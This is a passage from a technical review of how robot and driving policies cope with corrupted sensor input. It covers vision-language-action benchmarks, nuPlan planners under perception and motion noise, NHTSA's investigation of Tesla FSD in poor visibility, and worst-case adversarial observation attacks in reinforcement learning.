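| Sensor noise | Blur or fog in the images | 15.2 | 75.8 | 49.9 |
| Camera viewpoint | Position or angle of the outside camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 10.4 |
| Instruction | Wording | 23.0 | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, shadows | 8.1 | 88.7 | 76.8 |
| Background | Textures of walls and table | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
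| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 28.5 | 74.2 | 69.9 |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles | 3.5 | 31.9 | 38.7 |
| All variants | – | 15.6 | 69.6 | 55.8 |

Sensor noise, viewpoint and wording affect only what the policy receives, while the other changes alter the scene itself. The "sensor noise" category covers four kinds of blur and fog but no random errors in individual pixels, so a high score in that row is weak evidence that a policy can handle grainy images.

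Under sensor noise, OpenVLA-OFT kept 78% of its clean score, while OpenVLA kept only 20%. Part of the difference comes from the wrist camera, since OpenVLA has only the outside view. Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT lowered its score by less than 2 points on clean images, but by 26 points under sensor noise and 46 when the outside camera moved, so clean images alone would have shown almost none of the camera's value. Even without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT scored 35 points above OpenVLA under sensor noise, so other differences in design or training must also matter.

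Fei and colleagues also blacked out entire camera views. Success fell to almost zero when every view was black, but three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43%, 44% and 67% of episodes when only the outside view was black.

The high scores for reworded instructions are weak evidence that the model follows instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks when the instruction was deleted. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell to almost zero, and the arm usually still picked up the original object. The model had apparently learned which movement goes with which scene, so rewording the instruction made little difference.

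The instruction text still affects OpenVLA-OFT. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models under 22 perturbations at three severities. Adding distracting content to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to less than 1% of its rate without perturbations.

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that scored 88.1% under sensor noise, half a point below its clean score. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 scored 90.2% under sensor noise and 80.0% overall, with no additional training for the perturbed tasks.

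### How rankings change with severity

A single score for sensor noise averages over mild and severe faults. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes a model that scored 74% on the sensor-noise part of LIBERO-Plus. At the highest severity, it scored 39% to 47% on the three most harmful of the five corruptions.

*StableVLA* tests ImageNet-C corruptions at severity levels 3 to 5 and reports results separately for each corruption and level. The table shows success rates in per cent on the Spatial tasks under Gaussian noise, each measured over 500 episodes. VLA-Adapter is a small model with half a billion parameters, the StableVLA model is a modified version of it, and π0.5 is a larger VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

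| Model | Clean | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0 | 50.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 67.8 |
| π0.5 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 92.0 | 29.8 |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.0 | 98.2 | 93.8 | 32.4 |
| StableVLA | 96.2 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 74.0 |

Between levels 3 and 4, OpenVLA's success rate fell from half to almost zero, while OpenVLA-OFT's stayed near 90%. At level 4, all the models except OpenVLA were within 5 points of each other, so they would look about equally robust in a test that stopped there. At level 5, StableVLA and OpenVLA-OFT were at least 35 points ahead of π0.5 and VLA-Adapter. π0.5 had the highest score at level 3 and the second lowest at level 5.

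The ranking also depends on the corruption. Under level 3 Gaussian blur, π0.5 succeeded in 41% of the same tasks and OpenVLA-OFT in 87%.

Chen, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with motion blur. At the mildest of three blur levels, π0.5 and a model called TBD-VLA both kept about two thirds of their success rate on clean images. At the strongest, TBD-VLA still kept about two thirds, but π0.5 kept only 0.005 of its clean-image rate.

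Two tests with the same name can also differ greatly in severity. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and motion blur lowered its success rate only from 96.0% to 93.7%. That blur mixed each pixel with neighbours in a patch 5 pixels wide, whereas the blur radius in LIBERO-Plus runs from 5 to 35 pixels.

LIBERO-Plus also sorts its variants into five "difficulty levels", based on how many of four reference models solved each variant, not on the severity of the noise. Those four models therefore do worse at higher levels by construction, so their decline does not show how they respond to stronger noise.

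Guo and colleagues conclude that errors in the actions do more harm than errors in the inputs. But in tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, image errors did more harm than action errors. On average, the models kept 55% of their noise-free success rate under image errors and 61% under action errors. As with the laser-guided and walking robots, the disagreement may come mostly from the noise levels each team chose.

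### Repairing the image

One way to protect a VLA is to clean up the image before the policy receives it. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) trains a restoration network on pairs of clean and corrupted frames and places it between the camera and the policy. The table shows the success of π0.5 on the ten Long tasks.

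| Corruption | Without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 89% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 87% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% | 79% |

Restoration almost completely undid the damage from the lines and took 10 to 50 milliseconds of computing time. It made the policy worse under Gaussian noise, although the paper lists this result among the recoveries.

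Restoration helped SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, much less. On the same tasks, it lowered SmolVLA's clean success from 43% to 33% and its success under Gaussian noise from 13% to 4%. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that small models cope less well with the slight changes that restoration leaves in the image. They propose switching on the restoration network only when the system detects a fault, which would protect the clean score but not help with Gaussian noise.

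The restoration network had also trained on the corruptions used in the test and on frames from the same ten tasks. This matters most for the black square, which hides everything behind it. The network has to fill the gap from what it learned about those scenes, so it could produce a convincing but wrong picture if an object were somewhere unexpected.

Guo and colleagues tested a different image defence, BYOVLA, which uses outside models to find irrelevant parts of the image that influence the policy and paint over them. With one pixel in ten dead, it raised π0's success by 22.3 points, from 20.8% to 43.1%. But the average gain across all six image perturbations was only 4.0 points, partly because BYOVLA lowered success by 7.5 points when the colours changed and by 4.2 when the image shifted. The average gain against errors in the actions, instructions and surroundings was zero. BYOVLA also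 needed about 50 times as much computing time as π0, or roughly nine minutes per episode instead of 11 seconds.

An image defence does not protect against false readings from the arm itself, which can be just as harmful. In tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, errors in the reported position of the gripper cut average retention to 0.39. Only one of the 22 perturbations, covering part of the camera's view, lowered it further, to 0.33.

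### Changing the policy

Guo and colleagues also retrained π0 to produce the same actions whether its inputs were clean or perturbed. During training, an algorithm favoured the perturbations that were raising the policy's error most. They also trained it with small worst-case errors in its actions.

Retraining can be compared directly with BYOVLA because both started from the same policy. With dead pixels, the retrained policy succeeded in 93.8% of episodes, compared with 43.1% for BYOVLA. Retraining raised the average success rate over all 17 perturbations from 62.6% to 76.6%, and the success rate without perturbations barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.5%. Retraining takes time and computing power in advance, but the finished policy runs as fast as the original.

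The choice of training perturbations mattered. A version of π0 trained on randomly chosen input perturbations averaged 61.8%, slightly below the original policy. The successful version, like ETPNav in *NavTrust*, trained on the kinds of input error used in the test.

Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT with more than 20,000 additional demonstrations that varied the scenes and images, but the benefits were uneven. Success rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera and from 79% to 89% under sensor noise. The new data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success with an altered pose rose only from 22% to 30%.

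*StableVLA* changes the projector instead of training on corrupted images. The new projector weakens features that do not vary together with the others, on the theory that random noise is unrelated to the objects in the scene. At level 5, averaged over all corruptions, this raised VLA-Adapter's success from 29% to 70% on the Object tasks and from 26% to 45% on the Long tasks, with little change in the clean scores. The new projector adds fewer than 10 million parameters, but the model must be retrained with it. *StableVLA* also tuned one training setting separately for each group of tasks, which may account for some of the gain.

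The tests on a real two-armed robot are less favourable to StableVLA than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers smeared oil on the camera lens or put a plastic cover over it, and each model attempted four tasks ten times under each condition. StableVLA kept 81% of its clean-lens success rate, while π0.5 kept 70%. But π0.5 had a higher success rate with a clean lens, and it still succeeded more often with an obstructed one, in 46 of 80 trials compared with StableVLA's 39. A gap of seven trials could be due to chance, so these results do not show that either model works better with a dirty lens.

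Lee and colleagues change the policy during the episode. When the image suddenly deteriorates, the unused actions from the last block were still planned from a clean image. They adjust the policy to bring its new plan closer to those leftover actions, and repeat this at each replanning step. Under the blur and fog of LIBERO-Plus at the highest severity, this raised SmolVLA's success on the Long tasks from 43.9% to 53.2%. For a larger model, GR00T N1.7, success rose from 58.7% to 66.0%. Scores on clean images changed by at most one point.

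This method needs no examples of the fault in advance, but the episode must begin with good images. If the lens is already dirty when the arm starts to move, the method has no clean plan to copy.

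## Driving planners and cars in poor visibility

Many driving systems separate perception from planning, whereas vision-language-action models go straight from images to movements. Perception turns camera, radar or laser scanner readings into a list of objects, each with a position, size, heading and speed. The planner uses that list, usually with a detailed map, to forecast where other road users will go and plan the car's path for the next few seconds.

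This division lets researchers test a planner without producing any images, by giving it the object list directly. In most benchmarks the list is nearly perfect. nuPlan, the best-known one, comes from 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) explains that software labelled the objects after the drives, so unlike a moving car, it could also use later frames and had no time limit. If a van hid a cyclist for a second, for example, the software could fill the gap from the frames in which the cyclist reappeared. The team also left out night driving and heavy rain, because these would have made the labels worse.

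nuPlan gives the planner a perfect list of surrounding objects. The advantage is that any crash must be the planner's fault, but a high score is no evidence that the planner can cope when perception misses a car.

### nuPlan and its rule-based baseline

A nuPlan scenario lasts 15 seconds. In closed-loop runs the planner drives the simulated car, and the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements ("non-reactive" traffic) or respond to it ("reactive" traffic). The score is

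$$\text{score} = M \times \frac{5T + 5P + 4L + 2C}{16}$$

where $T$ stands for keeping a safe time to collision, $P$ for progress along the route, $L$ for obeying the speed limit and $C$ for comfort, each between 0 and 1. $M$ is a product of penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. A faultless drive that covers only 80% of the expected distance scores 15/16, or 0.94. The same drive with an at-fault crash into another car scores 0. Most papers multiply the score by 100.

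Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used nuPlan to compare learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule from 2000 for following the car ahead. IDM keeps to the centre of its lane and sets its acceleration to

$$a \times \left[\,1 - (v/u)^{k} - (d/g)^{2}\,\right]$$

where $v$ is the speed, $u$ the target speed, $g$ the gap to the car ahead and $d$ the safety margin. An engineer sets the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $k$ by hand.

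| Planner | Type | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 59 | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 | 42 |

IDM beat all three learned planners in closed loop but lost to all of them in open loop, where a planner only has to predict what the human driver did. The learned planners made only small errors when imitating the driver, but these errors accumulated once the planners were driving.

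PDM-Closed is Dauner and colleagues' extension of IDM. At each step it simulates 15 variants, combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane. Each simulation covers four seconds and assumes that everyone else keeps their current speed and direction. The planner then follows the variant with the best score, but brakes hard if it predicts a collision within two seconds. A version with a learned addition won the 2023 nuPlan competition, and researchers still use PDM-Closed as a baseline.

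Some of PDM-Closed's lead comes from the benchmark. Its scoring rule closely resembles nuPlan's, and the reactive traffic also drives by IDM. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that traffic with more realistic learned drivers, and rule-based planners scored lower while learned ones scored higher. Learned planners have also improved. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collects results for non-reactive traffic in which the learned Diffusion Planner scores 89.9 on its own and 94.3 with a rule-based refinement step, compared with 92.8 for PDM-Closed.

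The planner PDM-Closed performs almost as well with simple forecasts as with perfect ones. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that the planner scored 92.8 with its constant-speed forecasts, 93.8 with perfect ones and 41.1 with none. Inaccurate forecasts are only one kind of bad input, though, and the planner still had every object's true current position.

### Noise in the car's movements

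*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested PDM-Closed and four learned planners under noise. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner use imitation learning, PLUTO combines it with rule-based refinement, and CaRL uses reinforcement learning.

The noise affects the vehicle's motion, not its sensors. The planner still receives the exact object list and the car's exact position, but the car deviates slightly from the planner's commands. The results therefore concern recovery from movement errors rather than driving in poor visibility.

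At each step, the simulator added a random error to the commanded acceleration and the steering rate. At the low, middle and high noise levels, the standard deviations were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 radians per second for steering. The errors were either independent, like mechanical jitter, or correlated and fading over about half a second, more like a crosswind. The table gives scores at the high level in non-reactive traffic, averaged over three random seeds.

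| Planner | No noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise | Retention, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 0.76 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 0.59 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 0.68 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 0.93 |

Four of the five planners were within about four points of one another without noise, but the best and worst of those four were 34 points apart under the high level of correlated noise.

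Correlation lowered the scores of PlanTF and Diffusion Planner by roughly ten further points, but PLUTO's by only 4.5. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. The extra loss is well established for PlanTF. Diffusion Planner's extra loss of 10.5 points is less certain because its scores varied by about 7.5 points between seeds, although it had a similar extra loss of 9 points in reactive traffic.

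These figures probably understate the effect of correlation. Canevaro and colleagues used the same three settings for both kinds of noise to make them comparable, but their formula gives the correlated errors only about half the standard deviation of the uncorrelated ones. The correlated errors still did more harm, because errors in the same direction add up. If the simulator takes ten steps a second, correlated noise pushes the car's speed about one and a half times as far off over several seconds as uncorrelated noise does.

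Canevaro and colleagues attribute CaRL's resilience to its training, in which random exploration kept putting the car in awkward positions that it had to recover from. This explanation is plausible and matches the reasoning behind DAgger. But CaRL is the only planner of its kind in the test, and its exposure to noise is not all that sets it apart from the others. For example, its reward is close to what nuPlan measures, and *CaRL* (2025) describes a version with a reward tuned to nuPlan's weights. The imitation planners had also practised recovering from disturbed positions, using altered copies of the recorded drives, but this evidently was not enough.

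The team repeated the test on 1,182 new scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco, with many more pedestrians and cyclists. Without noise, CaRL scored 72.6 there, PDM-Closed 48.1 and the other three between 34 and 38. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that noise compounds the difficulty of unfamiliar streets, but their results are mixed. In non-reactive traffic with low noise, four of the five planners kept a smaller share of their score in the new cities than on nuPlan, mostly by a small margin. With high noise, all five kept a larger share, and PlanTF's share under correlated noise rose from 0.51 to 0.68. Planners that already fail most scenarios without noise have less of their score left to lose when it is added. The scoring was also more lenient, since a car could stray up to 3 m off the road before it counted as a violation, compared with 0.3 m on nuPlan.

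### Missed, false and misplaced objects

The IDM formula shows how an error in the object list affects driving. Suppose a car travels at 80% of its target speed, with $a = 1$ m/s², $k = 4$ and a gap equal to the safety margin. Its acceleration is 1 − 0.41 − 1 = −0.41 m/s², so it slows gently. If perception loses the car ahead, the last term disappears and the car speeds up at 0.59 m/s². If perception adds a false object at half the safety margin, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at 3.4 m/s². A 5% position error changes the acceleration by only about 0.1 m/s².

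Karnchanachari and colleagues tested planners with small input errors in reactive traffic. They measured how much the object lists produced by a moving car differ from nuPlan's, then added random errors of that size to each object's position, heading and dimensions. The score of a learned planner, UrbanDriver, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. A version trained on lists with such errors fell less, from 0.60 to 0.59, but scored lower with either kind of list. The test did not include missing or false objects, the errors that had the largest effect in the IDM example.

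Adding realistic misses is harder because they are not independent. According to *EMPERROR* (2024), a detector's errors depend on the detector and on the object's position and surroundings. Researchers therefore build perception error models, which imitate a particular detector's mistakes. Some also account for the weather, according to *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023). In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020), imitated errors reproduced collisions that the same planner avoided with perfect inputs.

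*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the modelling problem by using real detectors. The team drove a test vehicle through a city centre, ran three camera-based detectors on the recording and gave the object lists to two planners in 16-second closed-loop simulations. A run succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, broke no traffic rule and did not stall. The detectors had been trained on other vehicles' cameras, and the team tested each one before and after correcting for the new camera positions. The table sorts the six detector versions by mean average precision (mAP), which measures detection accuracy from 0 to 1.

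| Detector's mAP | PDM-Closed: success | PDM-Closed: at-fault collisions | Diffusion Planner: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | 89.7% | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.450 | 79.9% | 15.2% | 60.7% |
| 0.446 | 80.5% | 15.2% | 58.0% |
| 0.405 | 82.4% | 12.7% | 58.9% |
| 0.346 | 79.9% | 17.0% | 56.1% |
| 0.204 | 76.3% | 19.9% | 59.4% |
| 0.029 | 71.4% | 25.8% | 48.0% |

Even with the most favourable detector, PDM-Closed caused nearly twice as many collisions as with true objects. A test with perfect object lists would not have shown this increase. The differences between the three best detectors are small, and more accurate detection did not always improve driving.

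PDM-Closed still succeeded in 71% of runs with a detector that was almost useless, judging by its mAP. Presumably many runs required little or no reaction to other vehicles. Running the planner with an empty object list would show how many.

Diffusion Planner usually did slightly better with detected objects than with true ones. This may be because it reacts badly to some distant or irrelevant objects that the detectors missed, or it may be chance. The runs started one second apart on the same recording, so they overlapped heavily and amount to far fewer independent trials than the number of runs. PDM-Closed succeeded more often than Diffusion Planner with every detector, although Diffusion Planner's higher retention would make it look more robust.

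How long an object stays missing also matters. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the car ahead had reappeared. The controller treated it as a newly detected object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 18 m in that time.

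False detections may affect a planner's choices more often than missed objects. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared the object lists from one detector at lower and higher compute settings. The choice of setting changed the safety of PDM-Closed's plan in 45 traffic situations, but in only 6 once the researchers removed the false detections. The test was open-loop, so it does not show how often the car would have crashed.

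Most perception errors cause no harm. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searched for perception errors in Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system. Of 1,200 simulated rounds, 11 ended in a collision, a needless stop or the wrong destination. In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer at an intersection and hit it. In another, it detected the obstacle about 45% of the time in the four seconds before the crash, and reliably only in the last half second.

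When a car with noisy perception crashes, it is often unclear whether the perception or the planner was at fault. To separate the two, Look took UniAD, a network that contains both perception and a learned planner, and replaced only the planner with each of sixteen textbook methods. In 436 scenarios in a photorealistic simulator, nine of these methods scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, so a better planner could recover at least 9.8 of the points UniAD lost, using the same noisy perception.

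UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route, so UniAD's planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car. The cause could be perception or planning, because Look did not repeat the runs with true object positions. The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered straight at it, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not include the turn.

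### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A planner can receive the same empty object list when the road is clear and when the sun is blinding the camera. It can distinguish the two cases only if another part of the system reports that the camera is impaired. US regulators are investigating whether a widely used system reliably reports this.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone, with software meant to detect when they are impaired. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 2.4 million cars on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a 2021 Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

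On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) applies a different standard from the simulated tests. The defect it alleges is that FSD fails to notice its impaired state and "to warn the driver appropriately", not that it drives badly in fog. A system that loses most of its ability in fog could still meet this standard by handing over control early enough. Driving fairly well in fog would not be enough if the system gave no warning before it could no longer cope.

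In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records contained more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

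Tesla says FSD is designed to recognise impaired cameras and alert the driver, according to TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*. In April 2025 Tesla announced "photon counting", a method of reading the camera sensors more directly, which it said eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had this method. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended removing radar by saying that vision had become so good that radar only added noise. Radar can produce readings that conflict with the cameras, but it is much less affected by glare, fog and dust, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the cameras' errors.

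### Testing whether a system notices bad input

A warning is only useful if it leaves time to act. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, the driver takes 2 seconds to respond and the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s². The distance needed to stop is

$$30 \times 2 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 60 + 75 = 135\ \text{m},$$

so the alert has to come at least 4.5 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. In fog with 100 m of visibility, an alert triggered by the obstacle itself is already too late. The system has to respond to the fog.

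NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for the measurements that such a test requires. For each kind of poor visibility, Tesla must give the time from when the obstruction comes into view to when FSD recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD disengages. The agency also asks for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses.

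Because poor visibility is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose the cameras are impaired in 1% of driving time, and the software catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. With about two alarms in three false, a driver may well start to ignore them. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it then misses more real cases. NHTSA asks about this trade-off, including what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility and whether FSD missed more hazards as a result.

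NHTSA had separately investigated 695,000 Teslas for needless braking. It closed that investigation on the same day it sent the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

The alert's color and sound also matter. The letter asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks whether public statements such as Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate. A driver who believes that statement has less reason to watch the road in fog. The letter also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

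Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December, with no recall reported.

Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust, and how often it warned the driver in time. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

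## Perturbations chosen to do the most harm

Most of the tests described so far drew errors at random or imitated a physical fault. A worst-case test instead searches for the most harmful error within a stated limit. Security researchers use such tests to model someone tampering with the sensors. Some researchers also apply them to ordinary sensor noise, because a policy that copes with the worst error can cope with any other within the same limit. Others consider this a wasteful way to prepare for noise that isn't deliberate.

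### The state-adversarial model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the usual model of the problem in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They call it the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds an adversary, a rule that falsifies the observations, to the ordinary cycle of state, action and reward:

1. The world is in a true state $s$.
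2. The adversary picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from a set of allowed ones, $B(s)$.
3. The policy receives $\nu(s)$ and chooses its action.
4. The action takes effect in the true state $s$, which determines the reward and the next state.

$B(s)$ usually contains every state whose readings each differ from the true values by at most $\epsilon$. If two walls are 2.0 m and 3.0 m away and $\epsilon$ is 0.1 m, the adversary can report 1.9 m and 3.1 m, but not 2.0 m and 3.2 m.

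In a POMDP, the observation model $p(o \mid s)$ stays the same whatever policy the designer chooses. Here the adversary picks the false state that does the most harm to the particular policy under test. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the expected return under the worst adversary satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

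Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The action probabilities depend on the false state $\hat{s}$, while the reward and the next state depend on the true one. This equation takes a minimum over false states, whereas the odour-seeking agent's equation took a maximum over its own actions. Zhang and colleagues proved that starting with any guess for $V$ and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side converges to the exact answer. A computer can therefore find the worst adversary on a small problem.

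### A robot in two rooms

Suppose a robot is in room A or room B. At each step it stays or moves to the other room, and it earns 1 point if it ends the step in room B. With a discount factor of 0.9, earning a point at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The adversary may report either room to the robot.

| Policy | Clean return from A | Clean return from B | Worst case from A | Worst case from B |
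|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move if told A, stay if told B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always move | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Flip a coin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first policy is the best of the four when the reports are correct, but the adversary can reduce its return to zero by always reporting the wrong room. The robot then stays in room A, when it should leave, and leaves room B, when it should stay. The other three policies ignore the reports, so the adversary has no effect on them.

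No policy is best in both rooms. The robot can guarantee 10 points from room B only by staying regardless of the report, which earns nothing from room A. Always moving guarantees 5.3 points from room A but only 4.7 from room B. Zhang and colleagues used a similar example with three states to prove that there may be no policy that is optimal in every state.

They also proved that choosing actions at random can help, though it is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. In the table, the coin flip beats always staying when starting in room A and beats always moving when starting in room B, so no policy without randomness does at least as well from both rooms.

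These results apply to policies without memory. If the robot remembers that it started in room A, it can move once, then stay where it is and ignore every report, which gives a return of 10.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much return the adversary can take away:

$$\max_s \big[V_{\text{clean}}(s) - V_{\text{worst}}(s)\big] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}, \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

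$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in the true state and those in the false one. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. A policy that barely changes its behaviour when its observation changes slightly can therefore lose only a little reward.

The limit is very loose. In the two-room example, $\alpha$ is 2 × (1 + 90) = 182, although no policy can lose more than 10 points. The formula is informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about 5.5%. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, that threshold falls to about 0.5%. The formula is more useful as a reason to train policies that react smoothly than as a guarantee for any particular policy.

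### Searching for the worst case

Nobody can solve the Bellman equation exactly for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings, so testers search for an approximate worst case. This search is called an attack, even when the perturbations represent noise.

The cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. The tester computes how a small change in each reading would affect a loss $L$, such as how unlikely the policy becomes to take its preferred action. The tester then shifts every reading by the full limit in the harmful direction:

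$$\tilde{o} = o + \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_o L)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. This usually does more harm than a single large step because a neural network's output does not change linearly with its input.

Both methods try to change the current action, but a different action is not always a worse one. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On their grid, the best and worst routes pass through the same cell, and both move right from it. An attack that changes the agent's action in every cell stops it from moving right there, which keeps it from reaching the worst outcome. Their method first trains a second policy to get the lowest possible return, then searches for perturbations that make the policy under test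 copy the second one.

Another group of attacks uses a critic, an estimate of each action's long-term value, to search for the observation that triggers the lowest-valued action. These attacks work less well when the critic is inaccurate, so Zhang and colleagues trained a new critic for each finished policy, in a method they call robust Sarsa.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the adversary is a neural network too. If the policy stays fixed, choosing perturbations is a reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's action is the perturbation and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The adversary can therefore plan ahead, for example by steering a robot into a position from which it will fall later. The tester only needs to run the policy, without access to its internal workings.

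A learned adversary has to output one number per input, which becomes difficult with images. Atari games, a common test, have over 6,000 inputs. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how a later attack, PA-AD, avoids this problem by splitting the job. A network learns which action to trick the policy into taking, and gradient steps then find a perturbation that causes that action.

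*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies worst-case perturbations to networks that predict the results of actions. One attack alters the observation so that the network's internal representation resembles that of a different state, and the planner then plans from the wrong state.

### Weak tests overstate robustness

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks on policies trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The policies controlled four simulated robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for five of the attacks, leaving out one that was never the most harmful. All attacks in a column had the same limit on the size of the error.

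| Perturbation | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Guided by the original critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| Largest change in action | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

The Ant policy kept 93% of its return under random noise and would have looked robust in a test that used only random noise. With the learned adversary, the robot walked backwards. Gradient-based attacks can also be weak. The attack guided by the original critic did less harm than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

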